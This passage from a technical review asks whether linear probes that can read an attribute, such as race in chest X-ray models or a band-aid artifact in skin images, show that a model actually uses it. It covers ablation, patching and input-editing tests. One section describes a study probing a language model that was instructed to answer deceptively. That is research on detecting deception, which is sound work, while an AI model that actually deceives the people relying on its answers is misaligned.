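| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on radiographs, so it cannot have learned race as a shortcut to a diagnosis, yet the probe did as well on it as on the disease networks. For sex, the AUC was above 0.90 on all three trained networks. The test set had 38,240 scans and the confidence intervals extended about 0.01 on either side, so sampling error does not explain the similarity.

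These results show that the probe can't tell us whether the disease network uses race, but they don't show that the network ignores it. To test that, Glocker and colleagues ran two further checks. First, they trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its disease AUC was about the same as the disease-only network's, but its race AUC was on average 0.17 higher than SPLIT had found on the disease-only network. Race was thus much less accessible in the disease-only network than it could have been. Second, they looked at the main directions of variation in the disease-only network's last hidden layer. The first direction separated sick from healthy patients, and the plots showed no obvious pattern by race or sex.

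Some doubt remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). After Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set to balance race, age and disease prevalence, the network still detected 72% of effusions in Black patients, compared with 78% in White and 80% in Asian patients. The distribution of its effusion scores also differed significantly between Black patients and each of the other groups. The researchers found no strong evidence that the network uses race but warn that their plots could miss a weak correlation.

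Other researchers give probes more weight. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* fitted the same kind of probe to frozen networks for radiology, ophthalmology and dermatology, found substantial demographic information in all of them, and linked this encoding to performance gaps between groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* takes a middle position by measuring both how strongly a network encodes an attribute and how fair its predictions are. It treats a high probe score as a sign of a shortcut only if fairness varies with the score.

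### Removing an attribute and refitting the classifier

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, distinguished between encoding, use and group gaps on a larger scale. They took embeddings of 230,697 radiographs from six frozen pretrained models and fitted a linear classifier for each of ten findings. For each of 24 patient attributes, they subtracted the part of the embedding that a linear regression could predict from the attribute, refitted the classifiers and measured how much the AUC fell.

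| Attribute | Probe AUC for the attribute | Mean fall in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attribute that was easiest to read was among the least useful. The odds ratio between attribute and finding, which measures how strongly the two go together in the training data, predicted the falls in AUC better than the probe score did. The absolute value of its logarithm explained 50.6% of the variation in those falls, and adding the probe score explained only another 0.6%. If this also holds for artifacts, a developer choosing which artifact to test first should look at each one's correlation with the label before its probe score.

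Because Kim and colleagues refitted each classifier after removing the attribute, the fall in AUC measures how much the attribute adds beyond the rest of the embedding. If a classifier used sex but could do equally well with other information, the refitted version would use that information instead and the AUC would hardly change. A fall near zero therefore does not show that a classifier already in use ignores the attribute. The removal was also only linear, and a small neural network could still predict sex and race from the altered embeddings with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. The ranking of attributes did hold when Kim and colleagues tried a nonlinear removal method on five of them.

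Across the six models, AUC differed between racial groups by an average of 0.071. Removing race left the gap at 0.070, and removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation as well widened it to 0.079. Kim and colleagues think the gaps come from differences in how findings appear and are distributed across groups. A gap between groups therefore does not prove that a model relies on the attribute that defines them, which also matters for anyone who uses worst-group accuracy to measure a correction.

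### Does use require a readable artifact?

The theory of linear guardedness nearly implies that a network can use an artifact only if a linear probe can detect it at the last hidden layer. If pasting a band-aid onto photographs raises a class score on average, the average activations with and without the band-aid must differ, and a linear probe trained on enough images will do better than a constant guess.

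Even here there are two exceptions. The band-aid might raise the score for some photographs and lower it for others, so that the effects average out, or the developer might have too few images to fit the probe. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers that keep using visual cues after someone removes them, therefore measures the probe score separately from the cue's effect on decisions. In its experiments, linear erasure removed almost all the linearly readable information about the cue from the last hidden layer, but the study does not take a low probe score as proof that the effect is gone. At earlier layers the argument fails altogether, because the rest of the network is nonlinear and can use information that a linear probe cannot read.

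Huang and Chang (2025) report an apparent direct counterexample in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to count the black rectangles in images containing one to ten of them. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and keeps a vector of activations, called a token, for each patch. An additional CLS token collects information from the others through attention, and the network computes its prediction from the CLS token.

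Huang and Chang measured influence with activation patching. They ran the network on an image with two objects, copied one token at one layer into a run on an image with one object, and let the second run continue. If the prediction changed from one to two, the copied token had influenced it. They measured readability by training linear probes to predict the count from one randomly chosen token of each kind per image.

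| Token | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of copying the token |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | weak but rising | changes the prediction |
| Object, final layers | above 90% | none |
| CLS, middle layers | above 90% | none |
| CLS, final layers | above 90% | changes the prediction |

Tests on 20 pairs of images with different counts gave the same pattern. In two of the rows, the information is readable but doesn't influence the prediction. For the object tokens, this is partly because of the architecture, since nothing in them can reach the CLS token after the last attention step. The CLS token in the middle layers is more interesting because it already contains the count, yet the prediction doesn't follow it. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers may still be writing new information into this token.

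There are several reasons to think that the probe in the first row missed information that was there, so the row may not refute "necessary". The probe was weak because it had only 750 training images for 768 dimensions (100 images per count, with a quarter held out), and a probe trained on so few images can score far below what the layer allows. It also had to predict the exact count, while the copied tokens carried something vaguer. When Huang and Chang copied the token of a rectangle from an image with three objects into an image that contained only the rectangle, the prediction rose from one to two and never reached three. A token that encodes "there are other objects" can change a prediction from one to two and still be a poor guide to a number between one and ten. Finally, the accuracy was low but above chance, and a necessary condition requires only that some signal exists.

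The counterexample does refute a weaker version of the claim, that a higher probe score means more influence. The rule that an artifact must change the activations to change the prediction applies to the whole layer, not to each token. A developer who re-probes only the CLS token in a middle layer of a vision transformer could therefore find no trace of a band-aid that is still encoded in the patch tokens and reaches the prediction two layers later.

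*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. A probe detected the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but changing the activations there had no effect on the output. The same change past the middle of the network recovered most of the effect, although the probe detected little there. The study used one model and 28 base conversations generated by that model, so the result may not generalize. Still, correcting a network at the layer with the highest probe score could mean correcting the wrong layer.

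### Interventions on the directions that a probe finds

Bracket sequences such as ([{}]) allow a cleaner experiment because the correct computation is known: each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on such sequences. They probed the activations for depth (the number of brackets open at a given point) and for the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. They then removed the directions the probes had found.

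The probe's depth predictions correlated with true depth at 0.67, and in four harder versions of the task the probe explained between 71% and 89% of the variance. Removing the depth direction did not lower accuracy in those versions. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, from almost perfect to almost zero, while blocking a random link reduced it by 0.014. The network finds the matching bracket by attention and does not need the readable depth signal, at least at the point where Sharma and colleagues removed it.

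The distance result is weaker than it looks. The correlation was only 0.35, and the probe's squared error was larger than that of always predicting the average, so distance was hardly readable. The control experiment is also odd. Removing the two-dimensional subspace for distance caused no loss, while removing a random one caused an average loss of 0.197. With eight dimensions, the losses were 0.015 and 0.485. One possible reason is that probe weights, like filter-CAVs, tend to favour directions with little variance, so removing them barely changes the activations. If so, a removal without effect is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information.

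In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues instead removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares between one position and others. Attention to the matching opener fell by 0.78 to 0.89, and they conclude that the directions do take part in finding the opener. This removal also deletes anything else the network writes into the same components, so it probably overstates the directions' role. The probes used activations from the final block, and a removal there may come too late to affect the attention step that finds the opener. The same problem arises when ablating any artifact direction, because the result depends on whether the ablation comes before or after the layers that use the artifact.

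Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that a probe's direction mattered, but its largest components explained little about why. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98 in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". To compare the probe and the model using the same features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of 16,384 learned features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responds to small changes in them. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features, against about two expected by chance.

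They then removed sets of 16 features, or the whole probe direction, and counted how many answers flipped.

| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's output, counting how active they are | 17.6% |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest effect for small changes | 5.4% |
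| Random features | 0.8% |

The paper's title suggests a broader negative result than its experiments show. Removing the probe's direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers, and 16 features chosen with the probe's help did almost as well. Picking features by weight alone, without regard to how active they are, failed. The comparison covers one model and one layer. For a corrected image classifier, it suggests that the channels with the largest CAV weights are poor choices for pruning.

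Probe weights can also be arbitrary in a simpler sense. Tiwari and colleagues fitted a logistic-regression probe to the same activations with different regularisation strengths. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 most important features changed. As regularisation increased, their overlap with the unregularised probe's top 30 (shared features divided by all features on either list) fell from 0.62 to 0.07. Probes with nearly the same training accuracy can therefore lead to different conclusions about what the layer contains.

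### The angle between two probes

If a probe's score does not reveal reliance, the direction of its weights might. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a paper from a student workshop at the ACL conference, proposes the absolute cosine between a probe for the task and a probe for the shortcut,

$$\text{CDRE}=\lvert\cos(w_{\text{task}},w_{\text{shortcut}})\rvert .$$

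A value near zero should mean that the shortcut is readable but separate from the task, much as in scenario B, while a high value should mean that the model is likely to use it.

Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset, with an artifact in up to 99% of the training sentences. In one version, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". A third experiment used the natural word-overlap shortcut in sentence pairs. The robustness gap is accuracy on test data where the shortcut always works minus accuracy on data without the shortcut.

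With 10,000 training examples, the capitalisation gap was 30.2 points for Llama and 37.4 for Gemma, with final cosines of 0.28 and 0.23. The speaker prefix was perfectly or almost perfectly readable, but its cosines were only 0.007 and 0.009. Singh treats this as the harmless case, where the model encodes the artifact but doesn't depend on it. Consistent with this interpretation, a training penalty on the alignment narrowed the gaps for capitalisation and word overlap but had no effect for the speaker prefix.

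However, the speaker prefix, the supposedly harmless case, produced nearly as large a gap as word overlap, which Singh counts as a harmful shortcut. The gap for the prefix was 14.0 points for Llama and 11.5 for Gemma, compared with 15.0 and 13.0 for word overlap. In the runs with 2,000 training examples, Llama's gap for the prefix was 30 points. A model that loses 30 points of accuracy without the prefix is relying on it, whatever the angle between the probes.

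The cosines are also uncertain. For SST-2, Singh fitted the probes on at most 100 sentences, in models with more than a thousand dimensions per layer. Random error in the weights pushes the cosine towards zero, and two random directions in a space of that size have an average absolute cosine of about 0.02, so values of 0.007 and 0.009 could come from noise. In plots from other runs, the deep-layer cosine for the speaker prefix in Llama is roughly 0.09 to 0.15, about the same range as for word overlap. The main results come from one random seed, and an appendix adds "illustrative" curves for three more. The penalty reportedly raises accuracy on shortcut-free data by exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases. This is an unlikely coincidence for separately trained models, so the result needs replication.

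Even with perfect estimates, the angle would measure the wrong thing. In the two-neuron example, the artifact raises the first neuron by 2 and does not change the second, and the best probe for it has weights $(1,-0.8)$. Two possible heads show the problem.

| Head's weights | Absolute cosine with the probe | Effect of the artifact on the output |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$ | 0.62 | 0 |
| $(0.8,1)$ | 0 | 1.6 |

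The artifact does not change the first head's output, although that head's weights are well aligned with the probe's, but it does change the output of the second head, whose weights are perpendicular to the probe's. The effect depends on the angle between the head's weights and the artifact's average shift. Singh's task probe is also newly fitted on data in which the artifact is balanced, so it may leave out a shortcut that the model's own classifier learned from the biased training set.

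### Why a probe leans on correlated features

Part of the trouble comes from how probes learn. A small example illustrates the proof by Kumar and colleagues that a maximum-margin probe can rely on task features it doesn't need. Suppose one neuron responds to band-aids and another to moles. Four images have these activations:

| Image | Band-aid neuron | Mole neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Faint band-aid on a mole | 1 | 1 |
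| Clear band-aid on another lesion | 3 | −1 |
| No band-aid, other lesion | −1 | −1 |
| No band-aid, mole | −3 | 1 |

A probe that uses only the first neuron classifies all four images correctly, and the closest images are at distance 1 from the boundary. A probe that weights both neurons equally also classifies them correctly, with every image at distance $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The maximum-margin probe therefore gives the mole neuron as much weight as the band-aid neuron. This happens because the mole neuron happens to match the band-aid label on the two difficult images.

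Amnesic probing, a common test of whether a network uses a concept, can wrongly indicate use. The test removes the concept by iterative nullspace projection, and a fall in task accuracy is taken as evidence that the network used it. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, accuracy also fell for classifiers that did not use the concept. On MultiNLI, it fell to chance whenever concept and label were correlated at all in the data used to compute the projections. Stopping the removal at the first fall in accuracy did not solve the problem in a synthetic text task where they could edit the concept directly. When concept and label agreed in 80% of examples, changing the concept in the input moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points at that stage, more than before removal began.

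### Tests that must accompany a re-probe

The most direct evidence of whether a model relies on an artifact comes from changing the artifact in the input. The developer pastes a band-aid onto clean photographs, or edits it out of photographs that have one, and records how much the predicted probabilities change for the same lesion. She runs the same photographs through the original and the corrected model. She also pastes in a different patch of the same size and position, for example plain skin, to see how much of the change comes from covering part of the image.

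Some artifacts, such as a hospital's staining, are hard to edit. Kumar and colleagues propose a score for these cases that compares accuracy on the rare combinations of label and concept with that of a clean model:

$$\psi=\left|1-\frac{\text{accuracy of the model on rare groups}}{\text{accuracy of a clean model on rare groups}}\right|.$$

The clean model is trained on examples that all have the same concept value, such as images without band-aids. If the corrected model is 60% accurate on the rare groups and the clean one is 80% accurate, the score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. On a synthetic task, this score had a correlation of 0.83 with the effect of editing the input. Unlike a plain accuracy gap between groups, the score accounts for rare groups being difficult for reasons unrelated to the artifact, because it divides by the clean model's accuracy.

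A test inside the network can then show which direction carries the effect. The developer removes the artifact direction at one layer, keeps the rest of the network frozen, and measures the change in predictions. Several choices decide whether the result means anything:

- The direction should be the average shift that the artifact causes, as in a pattern-CAV from pasted pairs, because removing a filter direction can create reliance that was not there.
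- Replacing the component with its average is better than setting it to zero, which can produce activations the network never encounters, as *Inference Dynamics* notes.
- Removing random directions, scaled to change the activations by the same amount, shows how much damage any removal does.
- The same removal on a model known not to use the artifact should leave its predictions alone. Kumar and colleagues recommend this check for every removal method.

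*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses both kinds of test in sequence. It first masks the image regions that its analysis links to a shortcut, then suppresses the same regions in the network's internal representations. After each test, it reports the reduction in the gap between subgroups and the change in overall accuracy, so readers can see if the gap closed only because the model got worse.

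Removing a direction gives weaker evidence when the output stays the same than when it changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that later parts of a network can partly compensate for a removed component, by an amount that varies from input to input. The direction may also capture only part of the artifact, or the removal may come after the layers that use it. If pasting a band-aid still changes the diagnosis but removing the band-aid direction does not, the developer should trust the first test and look for the artifact in another direction or at another layer.
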